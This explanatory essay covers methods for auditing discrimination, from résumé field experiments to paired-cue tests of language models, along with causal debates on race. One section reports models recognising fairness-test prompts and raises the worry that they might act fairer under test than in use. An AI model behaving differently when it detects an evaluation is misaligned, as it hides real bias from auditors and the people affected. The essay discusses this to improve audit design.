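Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still states that it treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Neither this entry nor Lighthouse Reports' analysis describes a random sample of applicants. In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks*, Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues recommend taking one before a public agency tries out a model on citizens. Such a sample could have given the city a base rate that did not depend on whom caseworkers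 had chosen to investigate.

### The limits of random checks

Random checking takes many checks when the outcome is rare. In the invented benefits system, the department would need to check about 1,100 of the 9,000 unflagged claims in A at random to have an 80% chance of telling the biased account from the even-handed one. More than 1,000 of those checks would be on honest people. Checking 100 of the 500 disputed claims would take much less work, but the auditor would first have to know which claims were in dispute. Even the IRS data had too few random audits per year for some purposes, so Elzayn and colleagues combined five years.

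Checks also burden the people being checked. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and an audit can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made people report their taxes more accurately afterwards, but that audits by mail, which are cheaper, sometimes had the opposite effect. Amsterdam avoided some of the burden by ensuring that its early rechecks had no consequences for applicants, though an investigator who works only from existing files may miss things that an interview or a bank statement would reveal.

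Random selection does not prevent inspectors from making mistakes. Even the IRS's intensive random audits miss some underreporting, particularly among people with very high incomes. Mail audits can err in the other direction. The IRS generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply, even though the person may have been eligible. Elzayn and colleagues note that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers, so counting it as proof of a false claim would exaggerate their base rate of false claims. An agency that ran random checks by mail could make the same mistake.

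A second inspector could recheck some cases without seeing the first inspector's conclusion or, where possible, the person's group. Disagreements would reveal some errors, but two inspectors with the same training might make the same mistake.

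## Changing only the signal of group membership

The tests so far compare real people, and each requires an assumption about how the groups differ. A paired test avoids that assumption by changing only the signal of group membership, or *cue*, in an otherwise identical case. A cue may be a name, a dialect or an explicit statement of someone's race or sex. Economists used the method on employers for decades before auditors applied it to language models.

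### Résumés with random names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half the applicants had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. The researchers picked names from Massachusetts birth records and asked members of the public what race they associated with each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black people but which many respondents did not think of as Black.

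Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name improved an applicant's chances by about as much as eight extra years of experience.

An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, so the researchers sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random. The résumés sent to any one employer were not equally strong, but across the whole experiment the two groups had the same qualifications on average. A model has no record of earlier requests unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can send it the same file twice and change only the name.

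The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers or pay, and it covered only one way of finding work. Some employers may also have overlooked the names or not connected them with race.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. Later papers give different figures for the gap it found in favour of White names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

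### Why the test needs no base rate

Let d(x, g) be 1 if the system selects file x when it carries the cue for group g, and 0 if it does not. With n files, the average effect of the cue is

effect = [d(x₁, B) − d(x₁, A) + … + d(xₙ, B) − d(xₙ, A)] / n.

Every file appears once with each cue, so the two sets of files are equally strong or equally risky. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know how many of the applicants would have done the job well, or how common good workers are in either group.

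The test therefore also detects statistical discrimination. If an employer calls back fewer Black applicants because of a belief about average skills, the test will show a gap whether or not the belief is true. The base rate can become relevant again if the employer argues that the belief is accurate, but American law generally rules out that defence.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that a résumé experiment can give the wrong answer even when the applicants are perfectly matched. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains that this can happen because employers care about abilities that a résumé does not show, and these may vary more in one group than in the other.

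Suppose employers call back anyone they expect to score at least 60 points. The résumé is worth a fixed number of points, and each employer adds or subtracts a guess about everything else. The guesses average zero for both groups, but they vary more for White applicants (a standard deviation of 15 points) than for Black applicants (10 points).

| Value of the résumé | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back |
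|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 25% | 16% |
| 70 points | 75% | 84% |

An applicant with the weaker résumé gets a callback only if the employer's guess is unusually favourable, which happens more often in the group with the wider spread. An applicant with the stronger résumé misses a callback only if the guess is unusually unfavourable, which also happens more often in that group, so the group does worse. A researcher could therefore have found discrimination in either direction, depending on which résumé they sent, even though employers applied the same standard to everyone.

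In general, if a résumé is worth q, the standard is c, employers deduct a penalty k from members of a group, and their guesses have a standard deviation of σ, then

Pr(callback) = Φ[(q − k − c) / σ],

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A researcher who sends résumés of only one quality gets one callback rate per group, and cannot tell whether a low rate comes from k or from σ.

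Neumark's correction uses résumés of different quality. In the example, the 20 extra points move White applicants from 0.67 standard deviations below the standard to 0.67 above it, and Black applicants from 1 below to 1 above. The effect is 1.5 times as large for Black applicants, so the spread for White applicants must be 1.5 times as wide. Both groups would reach a 50% callback rate with a résumé worth 60 points, so there is no penalty for Black applicants. If employers had deducted 5 points from Black applicants, those applicants would have needed 65.

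Neumark's method works only if a better résumé adds the same number of points in both groups and employers' guesses about applicants follow a normal distribution. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. The method attributes the smaller increase to a wider spread in the guesses about Black applicants. It raises the estimated effect of discrimination from 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, though most of the main estimates are too imprecise to be statistically significant. Employers may instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would violate the method's main assumption.

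In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten experiments. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after correction. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Corrected estimates are usually less precise, so a loss of significance does not show that employers treated the groups equally.

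### When the auditor controls the whole file

Neumark notes that if employers saw only the résumé, their decisions about identical applicants should not vary at random. Many models fit this description. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes a related point about regressions on the output of a fixed algorithm: "There is simply no error term." Whatever the regression fails to explain comes from its being too simple, not from chance. An auditor of such a model doesn't need assumptions about employers' guesses and can measure the effect of the cue directly from each pair. Language models may add some randomness, which the auditor can measure by repeating requests.

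Part of the objection still applies. A model trained on past hiring decisions might have learned to treat one group's weak files more harshly and its strong files more leniently. A paired test would detect both effects, but an auditor who sent only weak files would get a misleading average. In the example above, an audit using 50-point résumés would find a gap of 9 points against Black applicants, and one using 70-point résumés would find a gap of 9 points in their favour. Auditors can avoid this by using test files that cover the same range of quality as the real ones, which the operator usually has in storage.

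The range of candidate quality also matters because a cue that lowers every score by two points changes decisions only for files within two points of the cutoff. An auditor who tests only excellent and hopeless candidates will find no effect on decisions.

### Fourteen models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters but replaced the employers with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant back. This produced 24,024 pairs per model.

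Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the human gap of 1.6 points, but it is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Keita and colleagues cite.

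None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. In a separate comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

They suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, favouring White names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showing no detectable gap in 2026. But the claim that bias changed between generations rests on a single model from 2023, and the study did not test what caused the change.

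### Three ways of asking

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question determines the result. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using 12 profiles in each field and 40 names. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates.

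None of the 36 comparisons they had planned remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher than White applicants, roughly half the gap in the charity study. The rankings showed no racial gap.

A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic cue. Listing someone first improved their rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that position had a larger effect.

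### Four ways of signalling race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) instead varied how they signalled the user's group. For race, they used a first name, an explicit description, a previous conversation written by a real person from that group, or African American English. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, such as what pay to ask for in a particular software job in Seattle, and chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

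In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues indicated racial bias in opposite directions, by more than chance could easily explain. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a racial gap in a direction that disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

The type of cue changed the answers more than the group did. Across all the questions, the shifts in a model's answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

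A reversal in this study may be small, because with up to a million requests per cue, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The dialect comparison also changes more than a signal of race, because it rewrites the question in African American English. The standard English version used for comparison does not specifically signal that the user is White.

### Why the studies disagree

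Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in 14 situations, such as how much to offer someone for a used bicycle. The models generally gave the worst outcomes to people with names associated with Black women. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

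| Study | Cue | What the model had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Names | Prices, salaries, chances of success | Worst for names associated with Black women |
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no to a callback | Favours White names in 2023, Black names or neither later |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, memberships, descriptive words | Salary estimates | Higher for men, inconsistent by race |
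| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Ratings, decisions, rankings | No significant gap after correction |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Four types | Advice | Direction depends on the cue |

The results conflict less than they seem to. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, names produced little difference between Black and White users, and the large differences came mostly from dialect and explicit descriptions. Gao and colleagues found gaps of about one percentage point or less in most of the later models, which Vohra and Ravikiran could easily have missed. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged five models, so a gap of that size in one of them would add only about 0.2 points to the average.

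Gaps between names also depend on how much other information the model has. When Salinas and colleagues supplied a relevant number, such as the estimated market value of a car, most of the gaps disappeared. Descriptions without a number had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps. A model may rely more on a name when it has little other information, so an audit that uses sparse files can overstate the bias of a system that normally receives full ones.

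Some cues convey more than group membership. Keita and colleagues described their male applicants with words such as "decisive" and their female applicants with words such as "empathetic". They then tested 300 résumés in which both versions had the same descriptive words. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Part of the original salary gap therefore came from the descriptions rather than from knowing the applicant's sex.

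A cue can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't connect it with a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the three models to guess users' race. OLMo2 never guessed that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have been responding to grammar or formality. If so, hiding users' race from the model would not help people who use the dialect, because they would still receive different advice.

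### When the model recognises the test

A request containing four identical résumés under names from four racial groups looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models such requests and asked what each one was for. The models always chose a fairness test when given a list of possible answers. In their own words, they described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

A test of this kind could hide bias if models behave more carefully during it than in ordinary use. Researchers who study employers have the same worry. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) sent four résumés to each vacancy, but no more than one a day, because evidence suggests that employers discriminate less when they detect an experiment. Keita and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring test produced gaps in interview rates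 of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to hide the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often with strong and weak files and in each place on the list. When asked an open question, the models now described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. When given a list of answers, they still chose "fairness test" 70% of the time. But they also chose it 74% of the time for similar requests in which all four names came from the same group, so including that answer in the list seems to have prompted them to choose it.

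It is unclear how much recognising a test changed the models' behaviour. In every request that the models readily recognised as a test, the candidates were also identical. The models ranked them as equal every time, but a model that was not trying to appear fair would also do this. The models also ranked candidates as equal when the only difference was a hobby.

### Forcing a choice between identical files

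An auditor can forbid ties, but the results may then be weak evidence about bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that differed only in a short section about the applicant's activities and interests. When nine models had to choose one of two candidates, they mostly picked whichever came first. They also preferred résumés with a neutral version of the section to those that signalled any ethnic background, including Anglo-Australian.

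When models were forced to choose in comparisons with Anglo-Australian candidates, the selection ratio was 0.39, far below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. A model would produce that ratio if it chose one candidate 72 times out of 100 and the other 28 times. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases. Scores out of 100 differed between the groups by less than 0.13 points on average.

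Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious. That is reasonable if the ratio is meant to measure how differently the models rate the candidates, because a forced choice can turn a negligible preference into a large gap. But if an employer's software makes the model pick one of two equal candidates, the losing candidate misses out however small the preference was. The auditor should follow the deployed system's rule on ties.

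### What else a name can signal

Names can also suggest social class, age or nationality. To check whether employers were reacting to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the callback rate for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name. They found little relationship. A name can affect treatment through class in one country but not in another, so their finding may not hold for a model trained on text from around the world.

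*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested class directly with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with wealthy families. When eight models guessed people's backgrounds, seven rated those with elite surnames significantly more likely to have high status than those with common ones. All eight rated elite surnames above other rare surnames, so the models were not simply treating unusual names as prestigious. Yet when the models scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places and legal aid, elite surnames brought no consistent advantage. Showing that a model associates a name with a group therefore does not show that the name will affect its decisions.

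The number of names matters as well as the number of requests. Suppose an auditor uses three Black names and three White names and sends each 10,000 times. One might belong to a famous athlete, and the model might treat it differently for that reason. More requests would measure the effect of that name precisely, but they would not show whether other names have the same effect.

### When the provider changes the model

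A paired test measures a model's behavior on the day the auditor runs it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. The models decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much, when only the founder's name and university changed.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a version of GPT-4.1, still had the same name and received the same prompts, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared. When Facchini tested it again five weeks later, the results had hardly changed.

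The evidence that this model changed comes from all nine measured effects taken together (p = 0.005). None of the individual changes was statistically significant after Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36). The clearest and most persistent bias was also about which university a person attended, which the law generally does not protect as it does race and sex. Still, the model did not always behave the same way under the same model name on the same service.

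Replacing a model can also change the form a bias takes. DeepSeek's older model funded graduates of elite universities more often than others, by 7 percentage points, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old results and checked only the amounts would think the bias had shrunk.

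Facchini found that providers give between zero and six months' notice of model changes, while New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each answer. Some changes are easy to miss. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

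### Designing a test that can detect bias

The auditor should copy the deployed system as closely as possible, including its instructions, the order in which it presents candidates and the format of its answers. The files should resemble real ones, with enough of them near the cutoff for a small effect to change some decisions. The auditor should signal each group with many names and at least one other type of cue, and report the result for each cue separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

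As a baseline, the auditor can also make a change that should not matter, such as substituting a different hobby or another name from the same group. If swapping one White name for another changes 3% of decisions, then a 3% change after swapping a White name for a Black one is not evidence of racial bias. The auditor can also improve a qualification that should matter. If adding five years of experience has no effect, the model may be using too little of the file for the test to be informative.

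A result of no difference is useful only if the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities of known size to their medical rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but it could not reliably distinguish the smaller disparity from zero. Planted disparities test only the statistical analysis, so the auditor has to check separately whether the model detected the signal in the names, for instance by asking it in a new conversation to guess the applicant's background.

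The auditor should also decide in advance what size of gap counts as negligible, such as less than one percentage point for a benefits department, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. This is called an *equivalence test*.

| Pairs tested | Flagged only with B's cue | Flagged only with A's cue | Estimated gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 points |
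| 2,000 | 16 | 14 | 0.1 points | −0.4 to 0.6 points |

Neither test finds a statistically significant difference, but only the larger one rules out a gap of one point or more. The published studies also vary in what they can rule out. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they could not do so for lending or emergency medicine. In the Chilean study, five of the eight models met the standard for a negligible effect. Two of the others showed no significant advantage for elite surnames either, but their results were too imprecise to rule one out.

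### Swapping cues in the benefits system

In the invented benefits system, an auditor could swap the names and other cues of group membership between group A's claims and group B's, across all 20,000 claims. If the bias account is true and the model treats the groups differently because of those cues, the higher flag rate will move to the other group's claims.

| | Flags on claims from A | Flags on claims from B |
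|---|---|---|
| Original cues | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Swapped cues, if the cues cause the gap | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Swapped cues, if the model ignores them | 1,000 | 1,500 |

In the case where the flags switch groups, the auditor would know that the model would have flagged another 500 claims from A if they had carried B's cues, and nobody would have to investigate them to establish this. The department might still argue that the same facts indicate less risk in A, and investigators would have to check some claims to test that argument.

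If swapping the names changes no decision, the flag rates will still be 10% and 15%, and both accounts of the system will still be possible. Group B may have more medium-risk claims, or the model may be missing 500 medium-risk claims in A for a reason unrelated to names. For example, those claims might include a letter from an accountant, which the model treats as a sign of honesty even though a quarter of the claims are wrongful. Few people in B can afford an accountant, so the model rarely makes this mistake on their claims. Swapping the names wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each claim would keep its letter.

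A paired test and an outcome test can therefore give opposite results for the same model. In the earlier example about changes of address, the model that did not use group membership would pass a paired test but fail an outcome test at the cutoff, and the version that did would do the reverse.

Changing a name, like blanking a field, can leave other signs of the group in the file. Chen and Xiao removed names from their résumés and gave every applicant the same language skills, yet the models identified the intended background about 76% of the time from the description of activities and interests. In a benefits claim, the auditor could change the postcode too, but the postcode also affects how much rent a claimant is likely to pay, so it might be legitimate for the model to respond to it. The pymetrics games had no name or other explicit signal of race to swap.

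## What it means to say that group membership caused a decision

When changing the name on a job application changes the decision, researchers usually report an effect of race. Some statisticians object that race can't have the kind of effect that experiments measure, because nobody can assign a person's race. Others accept that race can be a cause but disagree about what an experimenter must change to measure its effect. Auditors need to answer both questions before they can say that a model rejected someone because she is Black.

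### The argument that race cannot be a cause

Many statisticians define the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between two outcomes:

effect on person i = yᵢ(treated) − yᵢ(untreated).

Only one of these outcomes ever happens, but with a drug it is easy to say what the other one means. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, sets out an argument, drawn from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, that race is different:

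1. A person's race is a necessary property, which that person could not have lacked.
2. A Black applicant therefore could not have been White.
3. It follows that no claim about what would have happened to that applicant as a White person can be true, except in an empty sense.
4. The effect of race on that applicant is therefore undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

The conclusion is that race is not a cause. Holland defended the first premise by arguing that race could not be a treatment even in an imaginary experiment. He thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him if he had been Black.

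Marcellesi rejects premises 1 and 5. Against premise 5, Marcellesi argues that Holland's reasoning also implies that a child's primary school results have no defined effect on which secondary school the child chooses. Those results clearly influence the choice, so some causes have no defined effect of this kind. Against premise 1, Marcellesi imagines scientists randomly assigning genes and mothers to embryos. This experiment would be impractical and unethical, but Holland's rule allowed for such experiments.

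The embryo experiment would be of little use to an auditor. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, points out that a rejected applicant is not asking whether she would have got the job had she lived her whole life as a person of another race. In that life, she might never have applied. Weinberger thinks the real difficulty is whether anyone can vary race without changing a person's other characteristics.

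### What an experimenter can change instead

In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed studying perceived race, because an experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it to be. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. Anything settled before then, such as the applicant's schooling, is background.

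Marcellesi asks whose perception counts when many employers set wages. Weinberger adds that a good résumé experiment works even if nobody knows how many people were on the hiring committee. These problems are smaller for a model, which receives its input at a known moment. But it is less clear what it means for a model to perceive race. One language model responded to African American English without ever identifying the writers as Black, so its responses are only weak evidence of an effect of perceived race.

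Perceived race cannot explain every disparity either. Weinberger notes that if earlier discrimination left a candidate with fewer qualifications, the current employer's perception of the candidate's race did not cause that shortfall.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, instead treat race as a collection of elements. A researcher can change some of these, such as a name or a neighbourhood, without changing the whole bundle. Weinberger objects that they don't explain which elements belong in the bundle, and that a name is a sign of someone's race rather than a part of it.

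On Weinberger's own account, a résumé experiment manipulates a signal. Race normally influences which name an applicant has, and the name influences the employer:

race → name → callback.

The experimenter replaces the name with one the applicant would plausibly have had if they belonged to the other group. The applicant's race stays the same, but the result shows how race affects callbacks through the name. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works because such listings are normally reliable.

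The method fails when too many things carry the signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. People may interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so it is unclear whether a fair test should have kept the smiling. Weinberger also accepts that manipulating a signal cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

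### Whether holding everything else fixed removes race

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that such tests misunderstand what race is. She imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss that people are deferring to rank. On this view, race is also a social position, so an experiment that changes one trait and holds everything else fixed leaves out most of what race is.

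Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to job interviews in the same dress. The experimenter has held clothing fixed, but the employer sees a woman who follows convention and a man who breaks it. Similarly, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, may mean something different to an employer depending on the name on the résumé.

Kohler-Hausmann concludes that counterfactual tests alone cannot identify discrimination. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a theory of discrimination must explain which social practices make up a category such as race and what fair treatment requires given those practices.

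*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) raises the same problem for *counterfactual fairness*, which counts a prediction as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In the paper's example, an algorithm rejects a mortgage application from a woman called Nora, and the explanation given is that she would have got the loan had she not been Latina. To judge whether this is true, someone must decide what else about Nora would have been different, and different choices can give opposite answers.

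Weinberger replies that Kohler-Hausmann confuses what makes discrimination wrong with how to detect it. Giving a commoner a cape and stick would show whether people treat commoners and Royals differently on the pavement, though it would not explain why the society has Royals.

In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) accept that tests for discrimination are possible but object that researchers leave important assumptions unstated. For example, studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's income and criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who gives every applicant a clean record removes part of the effect of perceived race. The researcher may have a good reason for doing this, such as a belief that people with the same record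 deserve the same treatment, but needs to defend it as a judgement about fairness.

### Treating race as a summary of other facts

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to treat race as a cause while accepting that it is socially constructed. They trace the dispute to *modularity*, the requirement that each variable in a causal model can be changed without automatically changing the others. If names are part of what makes up race, race and names can't both be variables in the same model.

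Their solution is to use two models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Changing an object from crimson to cyan also changes it from red to blue, and nobody would ask to change the colour while keeping the shade. It still makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking, because every shade of red has the same effect. Mossé and colleagues call this match between the two levels *causal consistency*. They treat race as a summary of more detailed facts, which may include ancestry, appearance, name and social position. Changing a name can then be one way of changing race. A résumé experiment assumes that

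Pr(callback | do(race 1)) − Pr(callback | do(race 2)) = Pr(callback | do(résumé 1)) − Pr(callback | do(résumé 2)),

where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it.

This equation may not hold if different ways of changing race have different effects. Changing the university on a résumé from Harvard to Howard, like changing the name, might change which race an employer associates with it, but the two changes could affect callbacks differently. Mossé and colleagues say that whether race is consistent enough to count as a cause is largely an empirical question. They add that the comparison must matter morally, and they don't claim to have shown that résumé experiments meet either condition.

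Some language models appear to fail the first condition. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race often shifted a model's advice in opposite directions. Such a model may have a separate effect for each cue, with no single "effect of race" to report.

Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions. The first is whether a person would have been treated better if her race had been different. The second is whether she would have been treated better if society had constructed race differently. A paired test addresses only the first question.

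Philosophers still disagree about what race is and which comparisons reveal discrimination. An auditor doesn't need to settle either question to show that changing the name on a file changed the decision. To call the result racial discrimination, the auditor must also explain why the name stands for race and why both versions of the file deserved the same decision.

### Three claims about a lender

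Someone who says that a model refused a loan because of race could mean any of three things:

- The model responds to a signal of race, such as a name.
- It responds to another feature that stands in for race, such as a postcode.
- Earlier discrimination produced the features to which it responds.

A hypothetical lender uses a model that never receives an applicant's race or name. The model uses financial records and a postcode, which is either North or South. In each racial group and each postcode, 60% of applicants have strong finances and 40% have middling finances. The model approves everyone in the North but only applicants with strong finances in the South.

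| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| North | 800, all approved | 300, all approved |
| South, strong finances | 120, all approved | 420, all approved |
| South, middling finances | 80, all refused | 280, all refused |
| Approval rate | 92% | 72% |

A paired test on names needs no base rate, but it tests only whether the model responds to a signal of race. Here, the model does not receive names, so swapping them would change no decisions and the test would miss the 20-point gap.

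If the auditor gave every applicant in the South a North postcode, the model would approve everyone. The postcode therefore accounts for the whole gap in approval rates, and the auditor can show this without knowing how many people in either group would repay.

It takes more evidence to show that the postcode stands in for race. People in the South might repay less often, whatever their race, because a large local employer has closed. Or the postcode might predict repayment only because it is a clue to race and repayment rates differ by race. In that case, it would not help predict repayment among applicants of the same race. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs repayment rates for each race in each postcode. The lender might also have chosen to use postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants, as in redlining, and neither a swap nor repayment rates would reveal that motive.

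### Direct and systemic discrimination

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) separate a decision-maker's response to group membership from the effects of discrimination elsewhere. *Direct discrimination* means treating people from different groups differently when the other facts the decision-maker knows about them are the same. *Systemic discrimination* arises when discrimination in other decisions has changed those facts. *Total discrimination* is the gap in treatment between equally qualified members of the two groups.

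Let A(g, S) be the approval rate for people in group g with recorded facts S, and let q be their level of qualification. E means an average, and w and b stand for White and Black applicants. Total discrimination is

E[A(w, S) | w, q] − E[A(b, S) | b, q].

The next step is to add and subtract E[A(b, S) | w, q], the approval rate White applicants would have if the lender treated them as it treats Black applicants with the same recorded facts. This splits the total into

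direct: E[A(w, S) − A(b, S) | w, q]

systemic: E[A(b, S) | w, q] − E[A(b, S) | b, q].

The lender's model applies the same rule to both groups, so the direct part is zero. If "equally qualified" means having equally strong finances, the systemic part is the full 20 points.

Now suppose that staff who see names overrule the model and refuse more Black applicants in the South, cutting their approval rate there from 60% to 50%. The overall approval rate for Black applicants falls to 65%, and the total gap grows to 27 points. The formula multiplies the 10-point drop by the share of White applicants who live in the South, which is 20%, so direct discrimination accounts for 2 points of the gap and systemic discrimination for 25. If the calculation instead uses the share of Black applicants who live there, which is 70%, the split is 7 points direct and 20 systemic. Both versions are valid, and Bohren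 and colleagues also suggest averaging them.

The result also depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. One compares patients with identical files, another compares patients who told the nurse the same things, and the third compares patients with the same cancer status. The first finds discrimination against White patients, while the other two find it against Black patients. All three can be right, because nurses recorded White patients' histories in more serious language and Black patients knew less about their families' cancer histories.

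### Comparing equally creditworthy applicants

An auditor of the lender might define qualified applicants as those who would repay. Comparing qualified applicants needs a base rate, because nobody knows how many of the 360 refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 90% of approved applicants repay, whatever their race, postcode or finances.

| Share of refused applicants who would repay | Base rate, White and Black applicants | Approved, among those who would repay | Gap |
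|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% and 90% | 92% and 72% | 20 points |
| 50% | 87% and 79% | 95% and 82% | 13 points |
| None | 83% and 65% | 100% and 100% | None |

The gap could be as large as the original or disappear. In an earlier draft, also called *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) suggest correcting for missing outcomes with the method from the New York bail studies. Here, that would require applicants to end up with stricter or more lenient lenders roughly at random.

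Even if every outcome were known, the comparison would not show which of the three causal claims explains the gap, because it combines the effects of names, postcodes and everything else. It also would not prove a double standard, because a lender that approved anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying would make exactly the decisions in the middle row.

### Tracing the effects of earlier discrimination

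The decomposition does not show why more Black applicants live in the South. Landlords in the North may have turned some of them away, while others may live in the South to be near family or work. Bohren and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether differences in preferences should count as discrimination, since discrimination may have shaped the preferences too.

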